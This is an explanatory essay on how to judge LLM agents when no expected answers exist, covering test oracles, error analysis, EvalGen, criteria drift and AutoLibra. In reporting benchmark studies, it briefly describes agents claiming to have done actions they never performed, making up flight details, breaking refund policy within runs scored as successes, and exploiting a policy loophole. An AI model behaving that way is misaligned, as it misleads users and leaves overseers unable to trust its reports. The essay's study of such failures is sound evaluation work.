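# Specifying and Evaluating Correct Behaviour for LLM Agents Without Predefined Tests

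## What does it mean for an agent to behave correctly when no test was written?

Software developers use the word "agent" to mean a large language model that works towards a user's request over several steps, calling tools and reacting to their results. The tools are ordinary programs. An airline's support agent might have one that looks up a booking, one that moves it to another flight and one that refunds it. The model chooses which to call, in what order, and what to tell the customer. Developers usually check whether conventional software behaves correctly by writing tests, each of which pairs an input with the result the program should produce. For agents, they can collect plenty of inputs from users, but they mostly lack the correct result to pair with each one.

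A function that sorts numbers can be tested without storing the right answers in advance. A few lines of code can confirm, for any list, that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. The same kind of check works when more than one output is right, such as when customers are sorted by surname and two who share a surname may come in either order. Agents are hard to test because nobody has written down the property that all the right answers share, not because there are several right answers.

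### The traveller's message

Suppose a user of the airline's agent writes "my mum's in hospital, can I get out of Friday's flight?" The agent looks up the booking, issues a travel credit and tells the user. A trace, which some papers call a trajectory or transcript, is the full record of the run: the developer's instructions to the agent, the user's message, each tool call with its result, and the agent's reply. Deployment data consists of traces from real use and any feedback users leave.

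The message alone does not settle whether the credit was correct, because it does not make clear what the user wanted. "Get out of" could mean cancelling for a refund or flying the week after. Read literally, "can I" is a request for advice about the options and what each would cost. If the user meant that, they now have a credit they never agreed to. The user also did not say whether the mother is one of the passengers, or whether Friday's flight is one leg of a longer trip. The last point can matter a good deal. For example, *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks, includes a written airline policy that lets the agent cancel only a whole trip.

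Suppose the user did want to cancel. Under the same policy, the agent must first obtain the reason for the cancellation. It can then cancel any business ticket, but it can cancel an economy ticket only if the passenger booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, or the passenger bought travel insurance and meets its condition. The user's message contains few of these facts. Many are in the booking database, but some may not be recorded anywhere. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) quotes a version of the insurance clause that applies only if "the reason for cancellation is covered by insurance", and someone still has to decide whether a parent's hospital stay is such a reason.

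Whether the credit was correct also depends on the airline's policy. The policy in the successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (2025), requires refunds to go to the original payment method and lets the agent offer compensation certificates only to certain customers whose flights were cancelled or delayed. An agent that gave a credit out of sympathy would break these rules unless Friday's flight was itself disrupted. At an airline that lets staff turn any unused fare into credit, the same trace might be entirely correct.

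According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from the AI company Anthropic, two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on a good test task, and a task that falls short of this needs rewording. Two experienced airline clerks who saw only the traveller's message would quite likely disagree about the credit. A test writer could reword the task until they agreed, but that isn't possible with a message a real user has already sent.

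### The oracle problem

In software testing, a test oracle is whatever decides whether an observed behaviour is correct. The ordering check for the sorting function is a test oracle, and so is a supervisor who reads the traveller's trace and gives a verdict. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden and formally defines an oracle *D* as a partial function from sequences of test activities to true or false. Test activities are things done to a system and observations of its response. The function is partial because *D* may have no verdict on some sequences. A probabilistic oracle returns a number between 0 and 1 instead.

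To say how good an oracle is, they posit a second one, the ground truth *G*, which always gives the right answer and which in all but trivial cases nobody can know. For a run *a*:

- *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), so that every run it passes is in fact acceptable;
- *D* is complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*), so that it passes every acceptable run.

In general, an oracle cannot be both sound, passing only correct runs, and complete, passing every correct run. A check that passes the airline's agent only when it refunds an eligible ticket to the user's card may be sound, but it fails an agent that moved the flight because the user wanted that instead. A check that passes any run without an error message would pass almost every incorrect run too, including the one with the sympathetic credit.

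The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting an oracle at all. Its classic statement concerns programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place", which the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called non-testable in 1982. One remedy, which Barr and colleagues credit to Davis and Weyuker, is the pseudo-oracle, a second version of the program written by a separate team. Testers look for inputs on which the two versions disagree.

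The agent's problem only partly resembles Weyuker's. Her programs have a right answer that nobody knows yet, whereas people could know every fact about the traveller's booking, the insurance and the mother's health and still disagree about what the airline wants and what the user is owed. If a second, independently built agent also issued a credit, that would show only that the two agents agree. Barr and colleagues allow for such cases when they remark that correctness becomes a subjective assessment if human judges are treated as the final authority. Most of the research they surveyed had something firmer to work from, though. Of 694 publications from 1978 to 2012, they classed 317 as work on formally specified oracles and only 56 as work on what to do when no automatic oracle exists. Another 76 dealt with implicit oracles, which catch faults that are faults in nearly any program, such as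 a crash. Implicit oracles carry over to agents reasonably well, since a tool call that returns an error or a loop that never ends is suspect without any knowledge of airlines, but they would not flag the traveller's credit.

Agent benchmarks avoid this problem by writing down the answers. According to *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026), each task in *τ-bench* has a reference sequence of tool calls. The oracle compares the database the agent left with the one those calls would have produced, and checks the agent's messages for certain required strings. Chen points out that people treat such an oracle as the definition of success and therefore never test it.

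Writing down the correct answers is also difficult. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks, because an earlier audit by Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, including wrong expected results and ambiguous specifications. Researchers had time to write these tasks and a policy document to work from, yet about half contained errors, so it is hard to see how an airline could supply a reliable expected result for every message it receives.

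### One run or many

Unlike a sorting function, an agent can behave differently each time it receives the same request. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, argue that correctness for agents is often "distributional rather than point-valued". The same query may produce different but equally acceptable responses, and what counts as acceptable can shift with the context, the phrasing and the role of the person asking. They advise organisations to base acceptance criteria on properties of the trace or of outcomes over many runs, rather than on the output of a single run. For the airline, this might mean requiring the agent to confirm what the user wants before changing the booking in at least 99 of 100 runs.

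The variation between runs is fairly large. Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models each task five times, switching off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice wherever the provider allowed it. They scored the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. Averaged over tasks, outcome consistency was low for all the models. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action across runs, but they varied the order.

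An agent that wrongly issues a credit every time gets a perfect consistency score. Someone or something must still judge individual runs to establish that 99 in 100 are acceptable, so the distributional view changes the form of the claim without solving the oracle problem. It does, however, expose faults that no single trace can reveal. If two travellers who have the same kind of ticket and who each have a sick mother write in on the same day, and one gets a refund while the other gets a credit, each decision may be defensible alone, but the difference in treatment may still be unfair.

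### Outcome, route and message

An evaluator can judge a run by its outcome, its route or its message. The outcome is the state in which the agent leaves the world. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that ends by announcing that it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The route is the series of steps the agent took, including what it looked up and whether it checked the user's identity. The message is what the agent told the user. In the traveller's case, the outcome might be fine (the user is delighted with a credit), the route poor (the agent never checked the fare rules) and the message false (the agent promised that the credit never expires).

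Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often these come apart. They ran three models of 2025 on *τ-bench*'s retail and airline tasks, four times per task, and took the runs that the benchmark counted as successes. A language model with access to the policy and the expected actions then checked whether

- the agent's actions complied with the policy,
- its statements about the policy were accurate,
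- the data it reported matched what the tools had returned,
- it had really done what it claimed to have done,
- it had respected the user's stated wishes, and
- it had answered the user's questions.

Depending on the model and domain, between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one of the six checks. On the airline tasks, requiring a success to pass all six lowered GPT-5's success rate from 60% to 44% and Mistral-Large-3's from 40% to 9%. GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action after the user had confirmed it, then never issued the tool call. Mistral-Large-3 made up flight details.

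The paper's own manual review of all 131 flagged airline cases upheld about 94% to 95% of them, which suggests that false alarms were rare but doesn't show how many violations the checking model missed. The paper also treats every violation as disqualifying, so a slightly misstated policy counts as much as an unauthorised refund. The exact percentages therefore depend on how strict the rule is. Whatever the totals, I think the individual cases firmly establish that an agent can commit misconduct on the way to a correct final database.

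This conflicts less than it first appears to with Anthropic's advice that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took. Anthropic's reason is that tests requiring particular tool calls in a particular order fail agents that find a valid approach the test's designer had not thought of. For example, an airline's agent could acceptably ask for the traveller's reason either before or after looking up the booking. But a test can judge the path without fixing every step. It can set a few conditions that every acceptable path must meet, such as checking identity before any refund, and leave the rest open. Anthropic's own sample test for a refund request does something similar by including an identity check among its required tool calls and limiting the size of the refund.

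That sample also shows how people put a standard into a form that a machine can apply. A specification states what the agent must, may or must not do, in ordinary language or in code, such as "refund an economy fare only if the ticket qualifies for cancellation". A criterion is one checkable requirement on a run, such as "the agent explained the resolution clearly". A rubric is a set of criteria with instructions for scoring, and an LLM judge is a language model that grades a run against a rubric. In the refund sample, the judge assesses whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution and based its answer on the policy it had looked up, while ordinary code confirms that the ticket is closed and the refund processed. These checks all assume that a refund was the right thing to give, which is in doubt in the case of the traveller's message.

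Correctness may also depend on whose interests count. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 was scored as failing a *τ²-Bench* flight task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better solution. The airline might also consider this a failure.

### Four places to look for a standard

If nobody has written the expected result, the standard has to come from somewhere else, and there are four main candidates.

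- **People's judgments.** Users, developers or experts read traces and say which were acceptable, although the act of grading tends to change the graders' criteria, an effect known as criteria drift.
- **The agent's regular behaviour.** Developers infer rules from many recorded runs on the assumption that most of them are correct, which software engineers call specification mining.
- **Written rules.** The refund policy and the developer's instructions to the agent already state part of what it must and must not do.
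- **Relations between runs.** A metamorphic relation must hold between the results of two related inputs even if neither correct result is known: changing "mum" to "mother" should not turn a refund into a refusal.

All four have forerunners in the survey by Barr and colleagues, and they can lead to different verdicts on the traveller's credit. A supervisor might approve it as a decent gesture. Past traces might show that the agent issues a credit whenever a user mentions a hospital, which would make it normal but possibly a repeated mistake. The written policy might forbid it. And the agent could satisfy the metamorphic relation by giving the same credit for every rewording of the request, whether or not it should have given any.

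## Can developers state their criteria before they have read what the agent did?

Most teams that run agents rely on people's judgment and have no prepared list of right answers. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025. They received 306 usable survey replies and report mainly on the 86 about systems in production or in a pilot. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set (a curated collection of tasks with expected outputs). They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions of the agent. Of the other five teams, one built its benchmark set from scratch with expert labels, and four assembled theirs from existing test cases, logs and support tickets.

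Building such a set takes a lot of work. Regulated fields have little public data to start from, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. Feedback can also be slow. One team's agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approvals, and the team learns of mistakes only through financial losses or late approvals for patients. Coding agents are an exception, since a compiler and a test suite can check their work quickly.

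In the survey, 74% of respondents said that people check the agent's outputs, 52% used an LLM judge and 42% used fixed rules. Only 31 respondents answered this question, so 74% is about 23 systems, and Pan and colleagues recruited many respondents through their own courses, events and professional networks. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the interviews also suggest that human review is common, since every interviewed team that used an LLM judge also had people review some of its verdicts.

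A person who approves or rejects outputs all day applies some standard, but may never have written it down. To find out how such standards form, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, including chatbots, voice assistants and tools that summarise medical conversations. Twelve start with "vibe checks", in which they try the system and see how the answers strike them. Fourteen derive their criteria from qualitative material such as user sessions, experts' comments and their own reactions. One, who works on educational stories, lists what was good or bad about past outputs and turns the entries into criteria. Another admitted not knowing "what good looks like" before release.

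Having a score did not necessarily help. Seventeen of the 19 described what the paper calls the results-actionability gap, where a team collects evaluation results but can't tell what to change. One team had settled on measuring "groundedness", whether an answer rests on the customer's documents, partly because its members objected to that measure least. When a colleague asked what they would do about a score of 0.5, nobody had an answer. The paper attributes the gap mostly to the number of interacting parts in these systems, any of which might have caused a bad result. That is surely part of it, but a score of 0.5 also doesn't show what went wrong in the half that failed, so someone has to read those cases.

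### Error analysis

When developers do this reading systematically, practitioners call it error analysis. *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025), a guide that grew out of a course for engineers and product managers, describes the method. For the airline's agent, it would go roughly as follows.

1. The team collects a sample of traces. The simplest way is to draw them at random.
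2. Someone who knows the airline's business reads each trace and writes a free note on what went wrong, such as "issued a credit when the user had only asked about the options". Beginners should note just the first failure in each trace, because an early mistake often causes the later ones.
3. The team sorts the notes into kinds of failure. The note above might go under "acted before the user agreed", together with one about an agent that moved a flight unasked.
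4. The team counts the failures of each kind.
5. The team reads more traces until new ones stop revealing new kinds. As a rule of thumb, it should read at least 100.

The team writes criteria only after this, and only for some of the failures. Many are plain bugs that a developer can fix immediately. For a failure that is likely to return, the criterion might be "before changing a booking, the agent says what it will change and the user agrees". Husain and Shankar prefer pass/fail criteria to five-point scales, because graders disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and tend to choose middle scores when they are unsure. They advise against writing automated checks before building a feature because, they argue, nobody can foresee how a language model will fail.

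Their names for steps 2 and 3, "open coding" and "axial coding", come from qualitative social research. Open coding belongs to grounded theory, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in 1967. Researchers using it build categories from their interviews or field notes instead of starting with a list. When Pan and colleagues used the method on their own interviews, at least three of them coded each interview independently, and they then discussed their disagreements. The version for developers usually drops this safeguard, since Husain and Shankar recommend a single expert, a "benevolent dictator", as the judge of quality. This is quicker and gives more consistent labels, but if two experienced clerks would disagree about the traveller's credit, the team may never find out.

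The counts depend on how the team chose its traces. Reading conversations that ended in a complaint is an efficient way to find failures, but the resulting counts give little information about how common each kind of failure is among all users. Error analysis also doesn't supply a test oracle, because whoever writes "issued a credit when the user had only asked about the options" has already decided that this was wrong. It collects many such verdicts, attaches each to a concrete case and puts them in a form that other people can dispute.

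Husain and Shankar report that error analysis and evaluation took 60% to 80% of development time in their own projects. They describe their advice as "sharp opinions" that hold in most cases, and they sell a course on the subject. No controlled experiment seems to have compared teams that do error analysis by hand with teams that don't. The closest study tested an automated version.

### Reading traces by machine

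A busy agent may produce a few hundred traces in an hour, which is as many as a person can read. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the data company Scale AI that divides the reading among several language-model agents. "Scouts" read a small sample of traces and propose patterns. For each promising pattern, an "investigator" checks every trace, compares groups such as successes and failures, and labels the pattern confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. An "orchestrator" decides what to examine next and writes a report of the confirmed patterns, each with its frequency and a list of traces that show it.

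One agent answered exam questions with the help of Python code. In 94 of the 112 wrong answers for which it had used Python, the code ran without an error but implemented the wrong mathematical model. A developer who read five or ten traces might well notice one such case, but could not tell that such cases made up 84% of these wrong answers.

Manglik and colleagues tested whether the reports were useful by giving them to professional engineers, who had an hour and a half to improve a spreadsheet agent. The engineers could change the agent's scaffold, which is the code and instructions around the model. The unmodified agent solved 27.0% of the held-out tasks. Six engineers with an Insights Generator report raised this to 57.4% on average, while six with a report from a simpler arrangement of coding agents raised it to 43.2%. The difference between the groups was statistically significant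 (*p* = 0.016). On a harder set of professional tasks, with eight engineers per group, the groups scored 20.5% and 18.4% respectively, against a baseline of 19.4%, and the difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.053).

These results are encouraging but limited. Everyone in a group received the same report, so the study compares two particular reports more than two ways of producing them. When 12 experts rated the individual findings without knowing their source, they scored the two systems almost equally, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5. More importantly, no group of engineers worked without a report. Manglik and colleagues included that condition in a separate experiment, but with a coding agent in place of the engineers. The agent raised the spreadsheet score from a little over 40% to 78% with neither traces nor a report, and to 84% with Insights Generator reports. Most of the improvement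 therefore came from the coding agent's own work on the scaffold, and the analysis of traces added a smaller amount.

An analysis cost about $44 on two of the benchmarks and about $174 per round on the harder tasks, whose traces are longer. When the experimenters capped spending on the harder tasks at $50 per round, no system's reports led to a clear improvement over the unmodified agent.

The spreadsheet tasks came with a program that compares the cells of the finished sheet with the correct ones, so the system had labels showing which runs had failed and only had to find out why. An agent without predefined tests has no such labels. The system can still run, but it then reports patterns in the agent's behaviour without determining whether they are faults. For example, it might report that the airline's agent issues a credit in 70% of the conversations that mention a hospital, and someone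 at the airline would still have to decide whether it should.

### How many traces are enough?

"Read until nothing new turns up" is a vague instruction, because the next trace could always contain a surprise. The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, that makes it more precise. Suppose a team has noted *N* failures, and *N*₁ of the kinds on its list have come up exactly once. Then

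P(the next failure is of a new kind) ≈ *N*₁ / *N*.

If the team has found 60 failures and 9 kinds have appeared only once, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 9/60, or 15%.

We can see why by treating each of the 60 failures in turn as the last to arrive. It would have been new to the team only if it is the only one of its kind, which is true of 9 of the 60. The number of kinds that have come up 10 or 20 times doesn't matter, because kinds seen that often give the team no information about the ones it has yet to see.

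From the same figures, the team can estimate the chance that the next trace will show a new kind of failure. If it read 200 traces to find its 60 failures and noted at most one per trace, that chance is about 9/200, or 4.5%. The calculation also shows why 100 traces can be too few. If an agent fails one time in five, 100 traces will contain about 20 failures, and if 8 of those are one-offs, 40% of future failures will probably be of kinds the team has never seen.

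The estimate is rough when the counts are small. With only 9 one-offs, the 15% could easily be off by five points in either direction. It also assumes that the team drew its traces at random from the traffic it cares about, so it doesn't apply to a pile of complaints. It doesn't measure how harmful the missing kinds are. It also depends on how the team groups what it finds. If "promised a refund and never issued it" and "promised a callback and never arranged it" had each come up once and the team merges them, the two one-offs become one kind seen twice, and the estimate falls although nobody has read another trace.

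The best-known study of people grading model outputs found that what they counted as a failure changed as they graded. This is a deeper problem for the formula, which assumes that a reader would call the same things failures in the first trace and in the hundredth.

### EvalGen

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that helps developers turn their preferences into automatic checks. The guide to error analysis cites this paper as its evidence that people need to see outputs before they can say what they want. Shreya Shankar is the paper's lead author and a co-author of the guide, so the two are not independent support for each other. EvalGen was made for single prompts and their outputs, without tools or multi-step runs, but the procedure would carry over to traces.

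In EvalGen, the developer starts with a prompt and a batch of outputs. A language model reads the prompt and suggests criteria in plain English, such as a limit on length or a certain tone. The developer can edit or delete these and add others, and chooses whether code or a language model should check each one. A model then writes several candidate checks per criterion, either short Python functions or instructions for an LLM judge, each of which returns pass or fail.

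While the candidate checks run on all the outputs, the developer grades some outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An output is probably bad if it fails a check that nearly all the others pass, so EvalGen uses this to choose which outputs to show, alternating between ones that look bad and ones that look fine. For each criterion, it then keeps the candidate whose results best match the developer's grades.

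Agreement has two parts. A set of checks fails an output if any check in it does. The set's coverage is the share of bad outputs that it fails, and its false failure rate is the share of good outputs that it fails, with the developer's thumbs deciding which outputs are good or bad. Say a developer has graded 20 outputs, 8 as bad and 12 as good, and the checks fail 6 of the bad ones and 3 of the good ones. Coverage is 6/8, or 75%, and the false failure rate is 3/12, or 25%. EvalGen combines the two into a single alignment score, the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate:

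alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + (1 − FFR)).

Here both terms are 0.75, so the alignment is also 0.75. If the developer adds a check that catches one more bad output but also fails three more good ones, coverage rises to 87.5%, the false failure rate doubles to 50%, and alignment drops to 0.64. Adding a check can never lower either rate, so longer lists of criteria tend to catch more bad outputs but also fail more good ones.

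These measures correspond to the soundness and completeness of a test oracle. Checks are sound if they pass no bad output (100% coverage) and complete if they pass every good one (no false failures). Barr and colleagues defined both terms against a ground truth that nobody can know, whereas EvalGen uses one person's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also doesn't record why an output is good or bad. Suppose 2 of the 8 bad outputs are bad because they contain hashtags. A perfect hashtag check would fail only those 2, so its coverage would be 25% and it would look weak. Four participants in the study described below asked to grade each criterion separately. Written comments would give even more information, and AutoLibra, a later system, starts from those.

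Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system of theirs that takes no human input on the criteria. SPADE derives criteria from the prompt's revision history, then uses optimisation to find the smallest set of checks that covers them while keeping false failures under a limit. On 84 summaries of medical conversations, both systems covered 33% of the bad outputs with a false failure rate of 10%, but EvalGen needed three checks and SPADE five. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks covered 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine covered 49%, both with a false failure rate of 39%. EvalGen had only 16 grades per task, while SPADE had all of them, so a person's choice of criteria evidently made up for much of the missing data.

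Neither system did well in absolute terms. A coverage of 33% means 18 of the 27 bad medical summaries passed, and a false failure rate of 39% means the checks rejected about 20 of the 51 good product descriptions.

### Criteria drift

The paper became well known for a finding that came from watching people use the tool. Shankar and colleagues recruited nine practitioners who had built products on language models and gave each up to 40 minutes with EvalGen. Their task was to check the output of a prompt that extracts up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from a tweet, describes each in a sentence and leaves out hashtags. GPT-3.5-Turbo, now several generations old, generated the 100 outputs.

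The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they discovered what their criteria were through grading. The paper calls this criteria drift and describes two forms, each of which occurred in five of the nine participants. In one, participants added criteria when they saw a type of bad output they had not thought of. In the other, they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants initially required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model broke this rule, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

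The ban on hashtags was ambiguous. One participant thought that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the model could list "Nike" as an entity, provided that it dropped the symbol. Another wanted Nike left out altogether. EvalGen gave both the same check, code that looks for the "#" character, which matched only the first participant's grades. Further grading would not have helped the second participant, because all the candidate checks were based on the same misreading of the rule.

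One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades. At the end, the nine participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the checks matched their grades. Their ratings ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4. Shankar and colleagues attributed the low ratings mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria.

They conclude that it is "impossible to completely determine evaluation criteria prior to human judging". They doubt that participants would have settled on fixed criteria with more time, because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw, and new outputs would keep coming. They compare this to a court, where judges must keep refining the rules as new cases arise.

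This is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people and 40 minutes. The participants had no stake in the task and had probably never thought about how to treat a hashtag. An airline has handled cancellations for decades under a written policy, so its staff should have fewer criteria left to discover. But extracting names from tweets is a very simple task, and an agent that talks to a worried traveller, consults a database and moves money can surprise its developers in many more ways.

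### Learning or anchoring?

Drift may be a form of learning. The "#Nike" case revealed a real gap in the rule, and whoever noticed it ended up with a better rule. But seeing the outputs may also have shifted people's standards towards whatever the model happened to do. The change from "all proper nouns" to "most" looks like an example of this, since the participants had learned nothing new except that the model often failed. If the airline's agent tended to skip the identity check, nobody would want the criterion to become "usually checks identity".

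*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both possibilities. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay people who had once used a dietitian's or tutor's services. For each of three prompts from their field, such as a request for weight-loss advice, they wrote criteria for a good answer, read three models' answers, and then revised their criteria or added new ones. Five language models went through the same two stages.

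Participants wrote many of the new criteria in response to faults. After an answer on weight loss recommended diets that one dietitian considered harmful, the dietitian added a rule excluding the paleo diet and carb cycling. A mathematics teacher who had read an overlong explanation of the quadratic formula ruled out the superfluous part. Lay people asked for missing facts, such as a calorie threshold. These participants already had the relevant knowledge, and seeing a concrete mistake reminded them to write it down.

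Other new criteria described what the answers already contained. One answer began by saying that a breakfast cereal was a poor choice for the user, and a dietitian then wrote that an answer should say right away whether the product was an ideal choice. The criteria written by experts, lay people and models all became more alike at this stage. The dietitians and teachers wrote no criteria about visual formatting before they saw any answers. Afterwards, the dietitians wrote 1.4 each on average and the teachers 1.8, apparently because some answers had neat headings and bullet points.

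The language models kept closest to the answers they were given, and Szymanski and colleagues found that the models' new criteria did not respond to errors or gaps in those answers. Some contradicted the experts' criteria. After reading the answers to one prompt, a model required them to explain the glycaemic index, while a dietitian ruled the term out. Another model-written criterion called for a breakdown of the next steps in an equation, but a teacher wanted the tutor to stop after the first step so that the student could try it. The study used simple instructions and models from 2024, so current models might do better. Still, a developer who asks a model to read traces and propose criteria runs some risk of getting a flattering description of what the agent did.

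It's hard to say how much of the change was anchoring. A criterion that matches a feature of an answer may still be good, and perhaps the dietitians had always liked clear layouts but only thought to mention them after seeing an example. The study also had no group that revised its criteria without seeing answers, so the dietitians might have made some of the additions anyway. A better test would show one group answers with a certain feature and another group answers without it. If the feature appeared much more often in the first group's criteria, and the second group didn't complain that it was missing, anchoring would be the natural explanation.

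Another possibility is that people judge the same thing differently on different occasions. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas twice, usually about three weeks apart. Each time, a researcher rated six AI-generated ideas and one from a published paper. The published idea was the same both times, but the researchers did not know it would return.

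Their two ratings of this unchanged idea agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. By the paper's calculation, a single person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points on the ten-point scale to count confidently as a real change of mind. The second rating was 0.44 points higher on average, but this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). So despite the paper's title, the data do not show that judgment drifted in any direction, only that it varied a lot. The importance that researchers attached to qualities such as originality and clarity, as inferred from their ratings, did not change detectably.

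Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when developers tune a system to one round of human ratings. They fitted an automatic evaluator to the first round and used it to pick the AI ideas for the second. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch, but the score of the unchanged idea had risen by 0.44. Without that repeated idea, the experimenters would have had no reason to doubt the gain. After correcting for the rise, the difference was −0.16 points, with a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45, which is compatible with no improvement or a modest one.

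Rating a research idea is less clearly defined than deciding whether an agent broke a refund rule, so the airline's graders would probably be more consistent. But the result suggests that some of what the EvalGen study recorded as changing criteria may have been ordinary inconsistency in grading.

### Which criteria can come first?

Developers can state some criteria before reading what the agent did. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, the experts wrote their most specialised criteria after seeing only the prompt. Dietitians, for example, set minimum amounts of protein, limits on added sugar and acceptable calorie deficits. The airline's equivalents would be rules such as "refund to the original payment method" and "check identity before changing a booking". Such criteria come from professional knowledge or policy, and even frequent violations by the agent are not a reason to relax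 them.

Developers can identify other criteria only after reading traces. A policy writer is unlikely to specify what the agent should do when a message could be either a question or a request, but a developer who reads the traveller's "can I get out of Friday's flight?" will notice the gap immediately. However, a developer who reads 50 friendly conversations that all end in a credit may write "explains when the credit expires" and never ask whether the agent should have offered a credit at all.

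A team can guard against this with little effort by writing down the criteria it already holds before it opens the first trace, then recording each change together with the trace that prompted it. The team should be most suspicious of changes that loosen a criterion, and should be able to justify them with a reason that would still hold if the agent had behaved differently. For example, it could waive a confirmation because the user has named the exact flight, but not because the agent rarely asks for one. It also helps to slip a few old traces into each new round of grading, much as Zhang and colleagues did with their repeated idea. If the verdicts on those traces change but the criteria haven't, the graders are being inconsistent, and the team should not read much into small changes in the agent's score.

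Changing the criteria also spoils comparisons between versions of the agent. If last month's agent passed 80% of its runs under "all proper nouns" and this month's passes 90% under "most", nobody can tell whether the agent improved. The team has to choose one wording and regrade both sets of runs. It should also measure the final pass rate on traces that nobody used when writing the criteria, since a rule shaped around particular runs tends to suit them. Shankar and colleagues expect teams to have to regrade repeatedly, because replacing the underlying model or editing the prompt changes the outputs and can make the criteria drift again. Most teams with thousands of traces will use an LLM judge to regrade them, and will then need to check the judge against human grades made under the new wording.

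## Can comments from users and experts be turned into criteria?

A written comment can show what a thumbs-down doesn't, such as whether the traveller minded the credit, the failure to ask first or the tone of the message. It also spares users from having to state general criteria, which is difficult because of criteria drift. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns such comments into criteria. Trace2Eval does something similar with the reasons people give for preferring one output to another.

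### From comment to metric

One user of a travel-planning agent wrote that it was "pretty good at giving me a consistent itinerary and vacation plan" but "froze on the last couple of minutes". AutoLibra processes this comment in five steps, using a language model for each.

1. The model splits the comment into aspects, one for each point the user made. Here there are two, praise for the itinerary and a complaint about the freezing.
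2. It ties each aspect to the behaviour in the trace that the user meant. The praise refers to the actions that produced a 20-day itinerary for the Maldives, and the complaint refers to the end of the run. Each aspect also gets a plus or minus sign.
3. It clusters the aspects from all the comments by the behaviour they concern, whatever their sign. The complaint about freezing ends up with another user's praise for an agent that wrote and ran a Python script quickly. Each cluster becomes a metric, which is a criterion with a definition, a list of good examples and a list of bad ones. This metric is about responding promptly.
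4. An LLM judge grades every trace on every metric as +1, −1 or not applicable. Zhu and colleagues call each +1 or −1 a trait of the trace.
5. A model matches the traits back to the comments. If the judge gave the travel-planning run −1 for promptness, the complaint has a match. If the judge gave it +1, or if no metric concerned promptness, the complaint has none.

The last step yields two measures of how good a set of metrics is:

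coverage = aspects with a matching trait / all aspects

redundancy = traits with no matching aspect / all traits.

Suppose the comments on a batch of airline traces contain 50 aspects and the judge assigns 80 traits. If 40 aspects each match a different trait, coverage is 40/50, or 80%. The other 40 traits are unmatched, so redundancy is 40/80, or 50%. (EvalGen's "coverage" referred to bad outputs.) AutoLibra generates 20 sets of 4 to 13 metrics, keeps those within one percentage point of the best coverage, and chooses the set with the lowest redundancy. It then repeats the search with similar numbers of metrics until the scores settle.

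Zhu and colleagues had end-user comments on 197 traces from Collaborative Gym, an environment where people and agents work on tasks together. Five members of the research team wrote comments on 100 traces from each of three other datasets, one of simulated social encounters and two of web browsing, spending under five minutes on each comment. The best metrics covered 60% of the aspects in the social dataset and 88% in the two web datasets. Coverage was less than five points lower on comments that the system had not seen. Removing the good and bad examples lowered coverage by up to 30% on Collaborative Gym.

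The web results are probably close to a best case, because the commenters were experts on agents and were told to name specific behaviours and avoid general remarks. An airline's customers would fairly often write comments like "useless!!", which AutoLibra cannot tie to any behaviour.

People reviewed 40 examples of each step on five datasets. They rated 95% of the links between comments and traces fully correct, along with 92% of the judge's grades and 90% of the matches. If errors at the three steps were independent, all three would be right about 79% of the time. Nobody checked the clustering, because sorting more than 400 aspects by hand would have taken too long. This gap matters because clustering turns a remark about one run into a standard for all of them.

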